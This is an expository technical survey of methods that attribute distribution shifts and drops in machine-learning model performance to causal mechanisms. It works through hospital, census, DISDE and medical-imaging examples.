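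The graph connects education, occupation and income. The PC algorithm starts with all variables connected and removes the connections that independence tests do not support. At a lenient significance level of 0.2, chosen to avoid losing real connections, it removed none of the three. The directions were then chosen by judgement: education affects occupation and income, and occupation affects income. Boosted trees estimated the mechanisms for occupation and income.

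The mechanism for occupation given education accounted for most of the gap. The shares of education and of income given education and occupation were close to zero. According to this result, men and women with the same education and occupation were about equally likely to earn more than $50,000, and the gap arose because men and women with the same education worked in different occupations. The paper supports this by showing that men and women with bachelor's degrees had different distributions of occupations.

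As in the three-variable hospital example, the data could not have determined the directions of the arrows, and some conclusions depend on those directions more than others. Suppose that the arrow between education and occupation pointed the other way, for instance because people study to advance in jobs they already have. The candidates would then be P(occupation), P(education | occupation) and the same income mechanism as before. If that income mechanism is the same for men and women, its share is zero under both graphs. But the shares of education and occupation would have to be recalculated from different distributions. Budhathoki and colleagues say that the Shapley values are not identifiable if the graph is not, and they leave robustness to a wrong graph for further research.

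The attribution also depends on which variables the graph includes. The education variable does not include the subject studied, and the paper cites evidence that men more often study science-related subjects, whose graduates earn more. If the graph included the subject, some of what is attributed to occupation could be attributed to the subject instead.

The later *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) uses the same graph but reaches a different conclusion. It analyses hourly wages in a 2015 survey of 18,137 employed men and 14,382 employed women, using an estimation method designed to tolerate some modelling errors. Women earned $7.91 (24%) less an hour than men on average. Women's slightly higher education narrowed the gap, while the difference in occupations widened it by a slightly larger amount. These two contributions nearly cancelled, so most of the gap was attributed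 to the mechanism for wages given education and occupation. Among managers with college degrees, for example, women earned $13.77 an hour less than men.

The two studies differ in year, sample, estimation method and measure of income, so they don't directly contradict each other. A $50,000 threshold hides all income differences among people on the same side of it. But both studies use the same graph, so the arrows cannot explain the different answers, and the 2021 finding should not be taken as a general fact about the income gap. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* describes the wage mechanism as a residual that may include discrimination, differences in bargaining and work experience that the data do not record.

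*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares the age, education and income of men and women in the same 1994 census data, without a causal graph. It reports that women with less than 14.5 years of education were more likely than men to have lower incomes. This identifies a group with a large income difference, but it does not distinguish the effect of men and women having different occupations from that of unequal pay within occupations.

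### Following the causal order instead of averaging

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) revises the 2021 method. Dominik Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum worked on both. The paper argues against averaging over all orders when the graph implies a single order of causes. The revised method switches each variable's mechanism after the mechanisms of its causes and before those of its effects. In the chain, this means switching age first, then blood pressure, then admission.

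| Mechanism | Shapley share | Share in causal order |
|---|---|---|
| P(age) | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| P(blood pressure \| age) | +5.1 | +8.0 |
| P(admission \| blood pressure) | −6.0 | −8.4 |
| Total | +2.6 | +2.6 |

The causal order needs only four of the eight hybrids, including the source and the target. Zhou and colleagues combine it with a method common in business, which breaks a quantity down by arithmetic. Revenue, for instance, is units sold multiplied by average price. Plain arithmetic ignores the fact that price affects how many units people buy, so a price change can look like a change in demand. To correct this, they learn from the old period how many units to expect at each price. The share of units sold is then the average over days of

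(actual units − units expected at the new price) × new price

The rest of the change in revenue is attributed to price, including its effect through units sold. This estimate is provably unbiased if the arrow from price to units sold is correct, the noise is additive and independent of price, and the old relationship between price and units sold is estimated without bias.

In simulations with 100 observations per period, both the revised and the 2021 method came close to the true shares when only the price mechanism had changed. When both mechanisms had changed, the revised method was closer. But Zhou and colleagues define the true share as the share in causal order, so the simulations show that their estimator recovers this quantity, but not that it is the right one to estimate.

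They describe the other orders as causally infeasible, which is debatable. The graph orders the variables, but their mechanisms can change in any order. A hospital can tighten its admission rule while its age mix stays the same, so the hybrid with only the admission mechanism switched describes a possible hospital. The whole approach assumes that mechanisms can change separately, which supports including such hybrids. Following the causal order is a convention, though a clear one that takes little computation.

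Their evidence on the limits of the 2021 method does not depend on this dispute. With a correct graph of price, page views, conversion rate and revenue, it ranked the causes correctly from 100 observations per period but failed with 30. It identified more false causes than the plain arithmetic did when some arrows in the assumed graph pointed the wrong way. It also gave wrong answers when arrows between the causes were missing, and the accompanying software's check for faulty graphs did not reject the graph. On real sales data, monthly comparisons were too noisy to give significant results, so the study compares whole years.

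The 2021 method took minutes on a graph of 34 variables with a year of daily data, and more than ten minutes with confidence intervals. The revised method took 1.6 seconds in a real application and now runs on more than 130 business metrics. It also requires less causal knowledge, because only the causal arrows added to the arithmetic relationships have to be correct. But it applies only to quantities that can be written as sums, products or weighted averages of others.

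### Learning the graph from the data

If the causal graph is unknown, an analyst can try to learn it. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (Song, Mueller and Manatakis, 2026) describes COAST, a system that takes this approach. It was developed at the drug company Merck to find interventions that would move cells from one state to another. COAST selects variables that differ between the states, learns a graph, fits the mechanisms and applies the 2021 attribution method. For every variable whose distribution has shifted significantly, it calculates each mechanism's share of the change. It then ranks each mechanism by the sum of the absolute values of its shares, so that positive and negative effects do not cancel.

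In three tests on melanoma cells, COAST used a learned graph of 36 genes to compare 5,039 unaltered cells with between 132 and 170 cells in which experimenters had disabled a single gene. The disabled gene received the highest attribution score in every test. For B2M, the score was 1.58, compared with 0.062 for the next gene. These tests were favourable to COAST because experimenters deliberately changed only one mechanism, and disabling a gene directly affects its own measured activity.

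In simulations with 100 variables, ten of them altered, COAST identified 95% of the altered variables on average. Ranking variables by the size of their marginal shifts identified only 24%, as expected when changes spread to everything downstream. The 95% measures the whole system rather than the attribution scores alone, because COAST ranks variables first by how often its later optimisation step selects them and uses the attribution scores only to break ties.

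Song and colleagues warn against combining source and target data to learn a graph, because this can create dependencies that exist in neither dataset. The 1994 census study combined the records of men and women. If sex affects both occupation and income, they will be related in the combined data even if occupation has no effect on income among men or among women. An unnecessary arrow like this does little harm to the attribution if it follows the causal order, since it only adds a condition to a mechanism, but an arrow in the wrong direction changes the candidates.

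Song and colleagues name the quality of the learned graph as a key limitation, and their last application shows why that quality is hard to check. They compared immature and mature versions of the brain cells that produce myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The four genes that COAST selected most consistently are all linked to myelin or to the cells that make it. These links show that the selected genes are relevant to maturation, but genes for the components of myelin would become more active as the cells matured, whatever started the process.

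## Attributing a drop in model performance to causal mechanisms

A mechanism can change without affecting a model's errors, and a small change can greatly increase them if the model relies heavily on the affected variable. To explain a drop in performance, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the causal mechanisms as players, as Budhathoki and colleagues do, but use the change in the model's average loss as the payoff.

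### The model's error as the payoff

The loss measures the error on a single record, for example the squared difference between the predicted risk of death and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. (The average of this loss is called the Brier score.) If Perf(P) is the average loss under a distribution P, the value of a coalition C is

v(C) = Perf(hybrid distribution for C) − Perf(source)

The value is zero if no mechanism is switched and equals the observed change in performance if all are. The performance metric must be an average over individual records, so the method works for squared error and accuracy but not directly for AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

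In the earlier case where 80% of the second hospital's patients are older and half of those have low blood pressure, the model still predicts all four risks exactly.

| Mechanisms switched to target | Average squared error | Change from source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0816 | 0 |
| Age | 0.1136 | +0.0320 |
| Blood pressure | 0.0966 | +0.0150 |
| Both | 0.1376 | +0.0560 |

The Shapley values are 0.0365 for age and 0.0195 for blood pressure. Age therefore accounts for 65% of the rise in error, compared with 59% of the rise in the death rate.

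Zhang and colleagues prove that, when shares are calculated exactly, a mechanism that has changed still gets a share of zero if switching it never affects the model's performance. For instance, a hospital might record a new administrative code that has no connection with the outcome or the model's inputs. They also prove that exchanging source and target reverses the sign of every share without changing its size. The KL terms in the previous section do not have this property.

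### Reweighting the source records

Zhang and colleagues estimate the error under each hybrid distribution by importance sampling, which means giving some source records more weight than others. The weight of a record is its probability under the hybrid distribution divided by its probability under the source. Mechanisms that stay at their source versions cancel out, which leaves one ratio for each switched mechanism:

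weight = ∏ (i in C) P_target(Xi | parents of Xi) / P_source(Xi | parents of Xi)

For the hospital, the weights are as follows.

| Patients | Share of source | Weight for age | Weight for blood pressure | Product | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, normal | 45% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 18% |
| Younger, low | 5% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2% |
| Older, normal | 35% | 1.60 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 40% |
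| Older, low | 15% | 1.60 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 40% |

The analyst estimates the error with only the age mix switched by averaging the source losses using the weights for age alone. Weighting each loss by the product of both weights instead gives an estimate of the error with both mechanisms switched.

These weights are easy to calculate because the example has only four groups of patients and known probabilities. With many variables, or continuous ones, it is hard to estimate two distributions well enough to divide one by the other. Zhang and colleagues instead train classifiers to tell target records from source records. One classifier sees the variable and its parents, and another sees only the parents. Each gives the odds that a record comes from the target, and the weight is

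odds of target given Xi and its parents / odds of target given the parents alone

Suppose each hospital supplies 1,000 records. Among older patients with low blood pressure, 400 come from the second hospital and 150 from the first, so the odds are 2.67. This is partly because the second hospital has more older patients. Among all older patients, 800 come from the second hospital and 500 from the first, so the odds are 1.6. Dividing 2.67 by 1.6 gives 1.67, the weight for blood pressure in the table. For a variable without parents, the ratio of the two dataset sizes replaces the second classifier.

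The method needs at most two classifiers per mechanism and reuses them for every coalition. With 20 mechanisms, that is at most 40 classifiers for about a million coalitions. Zhang and colleagues train the classifiers on 75% of the source data and 75% of the target data, and use the rest to calculate each mechanism's share of the performance drop.

The classifiers for the outcome's mechanism require outcomes from both hospitals. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists labelled data from both environments and a known causal graph among the method's requirements. The need for labels limits the method's use soon after deployment. On the first day, a hospital can compare its patients' ages with those in the training data, but it has to wait for outcomes before it can attribute a change in the error.

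### Assumptions about the graph and the data

Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the causal graph and observes every variable in it, including all common causes. They also assume that the mechanisms can change independently.

Butler and colleagues use an invented case to show how an unobserved variable can interfere. A model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performs worse at a second hospital. The input distributions differ, so the researchers reweight the data, but performance hardly improves. They then discover that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the equipment.

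A complete graph would have one node for the patient's true vital signs and another for the readings, and the changed mechanism would be the distribution of the readings given the true values. But the hospitals record only the readings. In a graph without the true values, both the distribution of the readings and the risk of sepsis given the readings would appear to change. An analyst could divide the drop in performance between these two changes without suspecting the equipment.

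*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* deals with a related problem, faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. It treats the whole data-generating process as one mechanism and each processing step that produces a feature as its own mechanism. This gives little detail about changes in the population, but it can separate them from software faults.

The remaining assumption is overlap between the datasets. Any value that a target mechanism can produce for given parents must also be possible in the source, because reweighting can't create missing records. Patients who occur only in the source are not a problem, since they get a weight of zero. An analyst may therefore be able to run the attribution in one direction but not the other, even though the shares would in theory differ only in sign.

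### Three reasons for choosing mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for using mechanisms as the candidate set: the attributions are interpretable, actionable and succinct.

They consider the candidates interpretable because domain experts specify them by drawing the graph. A doctor who drew an arrow from age to blood pressure will understand what it means for that mechanism to change. This reason is weaker when an algorithm supplies the arrows, as one partly did in their intensive care study.

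Knowing which mechanism caused a drop in performance can help in choosing a remedy. The sepsis case supports this, provided the graph includes the measurement process. But even if a mechanism accounts for a large share of the drop, changing the model may not help. In the hospital example, age accounts for 65% of the rise in error, yet retraining on more older patients wouldn't reduce the error, because the model's predictions are already exactly right given its inputs. The hospital would need additional inputs that distinguish older patients who will die from those who will survive.

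The attributions are succinct because a changed mechanism counts as one item, even if it alters the distributions of many other variables. Hospital data offer some support for this. Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, learned a causal graph from the records of American intensive-care units. The hospital a patient was in affected the distributions of all 14 features and of death, but it directly affected only eight features: age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory values. The other distributions changed only through these eight. Attribution to mechanisms would therefore list eight items instead of 15, which is shorter but still hardly sparse.

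### A large shift that lowers the error

Zhang and colleagues derive exact shares of the performance change for a system with one input, X, and one outcome, Y. X is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σX², and Y equals θX plus Gaussian noise with variance σY². The model predicts φX, and the loss is squared error. Between source and target, the mean of X changes from μ1 to μ2 and the slope changes from θ1 to θ2.

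The model's prediction differs from Y by (θ − φ)X plus noise. The average of X² is σX² + μ², so the average loss is

(θ − φ)² × (σX² + μ²) + σY²

Applying the Shapley formula to the four possible combinations gives

share of P(X) = ½ (μ2² − μ1²) × [ (θ1 − φ)² + (θ2 − φ)² ]

share of P(Y | X) = (σX² + ½ μ1² + ½ μ2²) × [ (θ2 − φ)² − (θ1 − φ)² ]

Let μ1 = 1, μ2 = 0.5, θ1 = 1, θ2 = 0.5, σX² = 0.5, σY² = 0.25 and φ = 0.9. (The paper prints μ1 = 0 for this set-up, but the shares it reports require μ1 = 1.)

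| Mechanisms switched to target | Average loss | Change from source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2650 | 0 |
| P(X) | 0.2575 | −0.0075 |
| P(Y \| X) | 0.4900 | +0.2250 |
| Both | 0.3700 | +0.1050 |

P(X) gets a share of −0.06375 and P(Y | X) a share of 0.16875, which sum to the observed rise in loss of 0.105. The covariate shift lowers the loss because the target has more inputs near zero, where the model's wrong slope causes smaller errors. It lowers the loss by 0.12 when P(Y | X) has also changed, but by only 0.0075 when P(Y | X) is still the source's.

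The KL divergence gives a different picture. Its terms are

(μ2 − μ1)² / (2σX²) = 0.25 for P(X)

(θ2 − θ1)² × (σX² + μ2²) / (2σY²) = 0.375 for P(Y | X)

By this measure, P(X) contributes 40% of the change in the joint distribution. This correctly describes the data, but someone looking for the cause of the higher error could conclude that the new inputs caused 40% of the increase, when in fact they reduced the error.

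The KL terms do not depend on φ, so they are the same for every model. The loss of a model with φ = 0.5 would fall from 0.625 in the source to 0.25 in the target, because the new slope matches its prediction. The shares would be about −0.094 for P(X) and −0.281 for P(Y | X), so most of the improvement would come from the shift in P(Y | X), which harms the first model.

The size of a shift can be just as misleading on real data. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studies a model that recognises tumours in microscope images. It compares images from three reference hospitals with images from two others, which had different scanners. By two common measures of distance, images from both new hospitals differed from the reference about 25 times as much as random batches of reference images did. By a third measure, images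 from one new hospital differed about 130 times as much, and images from the other about 270 times. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first of these hospitals but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second.

Singh and colleagues likewise found that the size of the shift between intensive-care units correlated only weakly with the drop in performance. Neither study divided the drop among mechanisms, but both support basing the payoff on the model's errors.

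### Tests with known shifts

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on the five-variable example with the correct graph, using 20,000 target records for each setting. The model was a logistic regression on X1, X2 and X3. Whether they changed one mechanism or two, the method attributed the whole change in accuracy to mechanisms they had changed.

In one setting, both P(Y | G) and P(X1 | Y) changed, and the method attributed the entire drop to P(Y | G). This is reasonable because the model made little use of X1, whose coefficient was 0.40, compared with 1.99 for X3, which carries information about the hidden attribute G. A test for changed mechanisms would have correctly listed P(X1 | Y), but repairing that mechanism would not have restored the accuracy.

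Another test used coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed. In the source data, the colour matched the label 85% of the time, so it predicted the label better than the digit did. A neural network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour. When the link between colour and label changed, its accuracy fell, and the attribution method attributed the drop to P(colour | label). A second network, trained with GroupDRO, which reduces the error of the group with the highest error, relied on the digits. For this network, the attribution method attributed almost no drop in accuracy to P(colour | label). Its accuracy fell instead when the link between digit and label changed.

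The broadest test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model predicted a person's gender from the image alone. To control the shifts, Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator that follows a causal graph of nine attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick. They altered between one and six mechanisms at random and generated 10,000 images for each target. They ran 20 trials for each number of altered mechanisms and kept the trials in which accuracy changed by at least one percentage point.

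When they altered three mechanisms, they counted how many of the three with the largest shares were among those altered. The last column gives the expected result of picking the same number of the nine mechanisms at random.

| Altered mechanisms | Correctly identified | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% ± 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 72% ± 36 | 22% |
| 3 | 90% ± 16 | 33% |
| 4 | 85% ± 13 | 44% |
| 5 | 93% ± 10 | 56% |
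| 6 | 91% ± 9 | 67% |

The average is close to 90%, but the results with few shifts are more informative, because random guessing does fairly well when six of nine answers are correct. The result for two shifts is much weaker than the others and varies widely. The scoring also uses the true number of altered mechanisms, which an analyst would not know.

The test can penalise correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that some altered mechanisms do not affect the model's accuracy, so their correct shares are close to zero and may not rank among the largest. The score measures how well the method finds altered mechanisms, not whether the sizes of the shares are right.

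To check the sizes of the attributions, they altered two mechanisms together, one for wearing lipstick and one for having a slightly open mouth. Accuracy fell by up to 6%, and the method attributed most of the drop to lipstick. In the source images, the correlation with the gender label was −0.84 for lipstick and −0.04 for an open mouth. Lipstick was also easier to detect from the features the model used. The model therefore probably relied more on lipstick, which makes the division plausible, but they call this check an ad hoc heuristic.

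### Deaths in intensive care

In their first study of real records, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest to predict death in intensive care, then applied it to data from four hospitals in the South. The data consist of 10,056 Midwestern and 7,836 Southern records. They attributed the rise in the Brier score to the six mechanisms of the grouped graph described earlier.

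Moving a model between these regions normally reduces its performance very little. Singh and colleagues, using the same database, found a median change in AUROC of −0.001 between regions. To create a larger drop, Zhang and colleagues skewed the Midwestern training data towards younger patients by keeping 67% of the records and giving patients under 63 five times the chance of selection. The correct attribution should therefore include a share for age, though nobody knows how large.

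The Brier score rose by 0.0262, and age accounted for 0.004 of this, a share reported as 16.2%. Other mechanisms had larger shares, including the distribution of laboratory results given age, demographics and elective surgery. The age distributions were then compared, as a hospital analyst might do, and the South had many more older patients. Older Midwestern patients were added and the model was retrained. The drop shrank by 21.3%, and age was no longer a significant factor.

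This shows how an attribution can lead to a remedy, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had created part of the age difference by removing older patients, and the remedy largely reversed this. The drop is also a difference between two errors, so adding older patients could shrink it by raising the error in the Midwest, even if predictions in the South did not improve. There is also no reason to expect the reduction to match the original share of 16.2%, since retraining produces a new model that can respond differently to every mechanism.

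The larger shares are harder to interpret because the graph is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues based it on a graph that Singh and colleagues had learned with Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, but the attribution method does not allow for them. Singh and colleagues name several influences on care that the database omits, including a hospital's patient load, its budget and the social and economic conditions of the people it serves. A very busy hospital might order fewer laboratory tests and have more deaths, so a difference in workload could appear as changes in both the laboratory and death mechanisms.

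### Tumours in microscope images

The second study on real data used Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals that Guan and Zhou also used. For each hospital, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether the centre of an image contains a tumour, using features extracted by a standard image network. They then attributed the model's loss of accuracy at each of the other four hospitals to causal mechanisms.

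The graph has one arrow, from the image to the label, because pathologists assigned the labels by looking at the images. (The arrow points the other way in the skin-cancer example of Castro and colleagues.) A drop in performance can therefore be attributed to a change in P(X), the distribution of the images, or in P(Y | X), how pathologists label a given image. The method attributed most of the drops to P(X).

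There is no known answer to compare this result against. Zhang and colleagues note that it is consistent with earlier work in which adapting models to unlabelled images from a new hospital improved their performance. Such adaptation would probably not help much if pathologists at different hospitals labelled the same images differently.

The overlap assumption is a more serious concern. Guan and Zhou trained a simple classifier to distinguish images from a new hospital from those in the reference group, and its AUROC was about twice the baseline. The baseline compares reference images with each other, so it should be near 0.5, which would put the AUROC for the new hospitals close to 1. If a classifier can separate the hospitals almost perfectly, hardly any source images resemble those in the target, leaving few useful images for reweighting. If no image could have come from both hospitals,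 we also can't tell from the data whether they would label the same image differently. Guan and Zhou used features from a different network, so the overlap may be better in the features Zhang and colleagues used, but the problem is likely to arise whenever scanners leave a visible mark on every image.

### Scanners and annotators in multiple sclerosis

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* uses the method to divide a drop in performance between two candidate mechanisms, acquisition and annotation. The data are scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators.

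Differences between annotators likely affect the model's measured performance. *A contrast-adaptive method for simultaneous whole-brain and lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* compared the seven annotators using the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. The annotators' average agreement with one another was between 0.59 and 0.69. A model that copied one annotator perfectly would therefore score only about 0.6 to 0.7 when tested against another.

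In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on the other annotators' outlines. In another, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. The table gives the average contributions, in per cent, to the drop in performance, measured by the Dice score and by the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections.

| Experiment | Mechanism | Dice | F1 |
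|---|---|---|---|
| New annotator | Annotation | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| New annotator | Acquisition | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| New centre | Annotation | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |
| New centre | Acquisition | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

In both experiments, the mechanism that the researchers intended to change has the larger average share of the performance drop, by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6. If this pattern held generally, a hospital with different annotators could focus on shared labelling rules, and a hospital with a different scanner could focus on making its images more like the training images.

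But the spreads are larger than the averages in seven of the eight cases. For pairs of annotators, individual contributions ranged from almost nothing to 52.6%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular case, and a hospital that relied on them could easily work on the wrong mechanism. The result for scanners also comes from a single test centre. *Multi-scale Gaussian product-of-experts for missing sequence multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes the dataset as including scanners from three manufacturers and two magnetic field strengths, but with a harmonised protocol. Hospitals that have not coordinated their scanning may differ more.

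In each experiment, the method also attributed part of the performance drop to the mechanism that was supposed to stay the same. For the annotator experiment, *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* suggests that the annotators may have labelled different sets of cases or changed their habits over time.

The weights could be another reason. The study's printed formula uses the odds from a classifier given a variable and its parents, adjusted for the sizes of the datasets. Unlike the formula of Zhang and colleagues, it does not divide by the odds given the parents alone. In the hospital example, this would give older patients with low blood pressure a weight of 2.67 for the blood-pressure mechanism instead of 1.67, so part of the change in age would count as a change in blood pressure. If the software follows the printed formula, a change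 of scanner would affect the weights for annotation in the same way, because the image is a parent of the outline. The study proposes future synthetic experiments with known shifts, which would reveal such an error.

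## Explaining performance drops without a causal graph

Most people who maintain a model do not have a causal graph of its data. Drawing a graph for the 34 census variables in one of the studies below would mean deciding, for each of 561 pairs, whether there is an arrow and which way it points. Even the six-node graph that Zhang and colleagues used for intensive care came partly from an algorithm. If an arrow points the wrong way, the shares can still sum to the observed drop, so a wrong attribution may look like a correct one.

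A full causal graph may also be unnecessary, because many decisions need only a coarse answer, such as whether to reweight old data or pay for new labels. A rough causal order is often obvious. For example, demographics come before diagnoses, which come before hospital readmission. Where the order isn't obvious, an analyst can treat a possible shift as a hypothesis and compare its consequences with the data.

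### Splitting the drop into covariate and outcome shift

The coarsest useful set of candidate shifts has two members, P(X) and P(Y | X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a method called DISDE to divide a drop in performance between them. The main difficulty is overlap, because one can compare P(Y | X) between two datasets only for inputs that occur in both. Zhang and colleagues' reweighting fails when the target contains patients unlike any in the source.

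DISDE gets around this with a third distribution of inputs, the shared distribution. It gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets and none to inputs that occur in only one. If p and q are the source and target densities, the shared density at x is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / [ p(x) + q(x) ]

Let L(A, B) be the average loss when the inputs come from distribution A and the outcomes, given the inputs, come from dataset B. The change in loss then splits exactly into three terms:

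L(target, target) − L(source, source) = [ L(shared, source) − L(source, source) ] + [ L(shared, target) − L(shared, source) ] + [ L(target, target) − L(shared, target) ]

Suppose that one hospital treats nobody aged 85 or over, while half of a second hospital's patients are that old.

| Patients | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Loss in source | Loss in target |
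|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 65 to 84 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 85 and over | 0% | 50% | 0% | unknown | 0.20 |

The average loss rises in three steps, and Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each.

| Inputs and outcomes | Average loss | Change | Remedy if the change is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source inputs, source outcomes | 0.0550 | | |
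| Shared inputs, source outcomes | 0.0640 | +0.0090 | Reweight the existing data |
| Shared inputs, target outcomes | 0.0840 | +0.0200 | Collect new labels or add an input |
| Target inputs, target outcomes | 0.1475 | +0.0635 | Collect data on the unfamiliar patients |

Most of the rise in loss comes from types of patients the first hospital never sees. Nobody can tell from these data whether such patients would have been equally hard to predict there, so DISDE doesn't divide their part of the rise between covariate and outcome shift.

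Cai and colleagues estimate the two middle rows by training one classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the source and target datasets are the same size, each record's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the other dataset. These weights lie between 0 and 1 before rescaling, whereas a ratio of two densities can be arbitrarily large. The method needs enough outcomes from the target to evaluate a model, but not enough to train one.

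The three terms depend on the choice of shared distribution. If its density were proportional to the smaller of p and q, the two younger groups would each make up half of it, and the terms would be 0.015, 0.025 and 0.0525. Cai and colleagues say that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice. They also call the division between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating the two as similar in practice.

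### What the split can guide

Cai and colleagues tried the remedies on American census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In one test, they trained it only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. DISDE attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training a new model on more people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. In another test, the training data included older people but overrepresented young people. The term for familiar but harder inputs was now larger, so they tried reweighting, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

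A third model had an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed a substantial part of this drop to outcome shift. Adding education to the inputs raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%, but DISDE's split did not show that education was missing. The researchers knew to add it because they had removed it to create the shift. An analyst without that knowledge would have had to guess which input to add.

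The split can also show why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues studied a model that classifies land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. A method called DANN, which trains a network to use features that look alike in the source and target, did no better than ordinary training. When they applied DISDE to the learned features instead of the raw images, DANN had a smaller loss than ordinary training from shifts in the features but a much larger one from shifts in the outcome given the features, because the features had become more alike but their relationship to land use was less stable.

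The split has a more basic limitation when the outcome causes the inputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution is ill-specified without causal knowledge, using two small systems. In one, X is Gaussian with variance 1, and Y equals X plus standard Gaussian noise. In the other, Y is the cause and X the effect. The model predicts φX in both, and only the mean of the cause changes, from μ1 to μ2. Both systems have the same rise in average squared error:

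(1 − φ)² × (μ2² − μ1²)

With φ = 0.5, μ1 = 0 and μ2 = 2, the expected loss rises by 1. If X causes Y, DISDE correctly attributes the whole rise to covariate shift. If Y causes X, DISDE attributes the whole rise to outcome shift, because the expected loss at every value of X is 0.5 in the source and 1.5 in the target. P(Y | X) has indeed changed, but the mechanism by which Y produces X has not. If Y were the severity of a disease and X a symptom, the only difference would be that the second hospital has sicker patients.

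DISDE can condition on Y instead of X, which measures label shift. It would then attribute the whole rise in the second system to P(Y), the mechanism that changed. To choose between these settings, the analyst has to know which variable is the cause. Even a two-block decomposition therefore requires a causal judgement, though a much easier one than specifying a full graph.

### Marginals, and each feature given the rest

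An analyst who wants to attribute a performance drop to individual variables can start from the n marginal distributions or from the n conditional distributions of one variable given all the others. Published methods use both sets, in settings where they are more reasonable than they seem in general.

In *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2021) resample the external hospital's records until a factor, such as age, has the same marginal distribution as at the original hospital. A factor's Shapley value is the performance recovered by matching it, averaged over random orders of matching the factors. They report the part of the drop that matching can't recover as a separate, unexplained term.

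Wu and colleagues studied models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from three American hospital datasets. Across six transfers, the method explained 27% of the performance gap on average and 60% at best. The angle of the X-ray and the patient's other diagnoses mattered most. The method explained almost none of the gap for transfers in either direction between Stanford and a Boston hospital, which the researchers attribute to how little information the datasets had in common.

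They match the factors one after another instead of matching their joint distribution, so a later match can disturb an earlier one. In the hospital example with two changes, matching age first gives 50% older patients, as at the first hospital. Matching blood pressure next reduces this to 45%, because it gives less weight to patients with low blood pressure, who are mostly older.

In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) look for a hacked sensor in a network by testing whether each sensor's distribution given all the others has changed. An attacker can replay yesterday's readings, which leaves the sensor's marginal distribution unchanged and makes tests on marginals nearly useless. The conditional test can detect the attack because the replayed readings no longer agree with those of nearby sensors. The method locates a shift but does not measure its effect on a model's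 performance.

Kulinski and colleagues assume that no sensor's value causes another's, which makes this approach reasonable. Two vibration sensors on the same machine agree because both respond to the machine, and an attack on one doesn't change the other's readings. In hospital data, however, age affects blood pressure. A change in P(blood pressure | age) alone would also change the distribution of age given blood pressure, so the method could flag age even though the mechanism that determines age is the same.

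### Hypothesising a shift in some of the inputs

Matching a single factor involves an assumption about the other variables. When Wu and colleagues resample by age, they assume a partial shift in age, in which the other variables keep their distribution given age. Changing the age distribution therefore also changes the distributions of variables related to age.

In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) build on such shifts without assuming that they are correct. They first divide the inputs into baseline variables W, such as demographics, and the remaining inputs Z, such as diagnoses. They then switch P(W), P(Z | W) and P(Y | W, Z) to their target versions, in that order. This is attribution in causal order on a graph with only three nodes, and it divides the drop into three terms.

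They then look inside the last two terms. For a subset s of the variables in Z, with −s denoting the others, the partial covariate shift is

P_target(Z_s | W) × P_source(Z_−s | Z_s, W)

It describes what would happen if the chosen variables changed and the others responded as they did in the source. One could score this hypothesis by the average change in performance it produces, as Wu and colleagues do, but a wrong hypothesis can produce a large average change. Feng and colleagues instead compare the hypothesised and actual changes separately for each value of W:

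v(s) = 1 − average of (hypothesised change − actual change)² / average of (actual change)²

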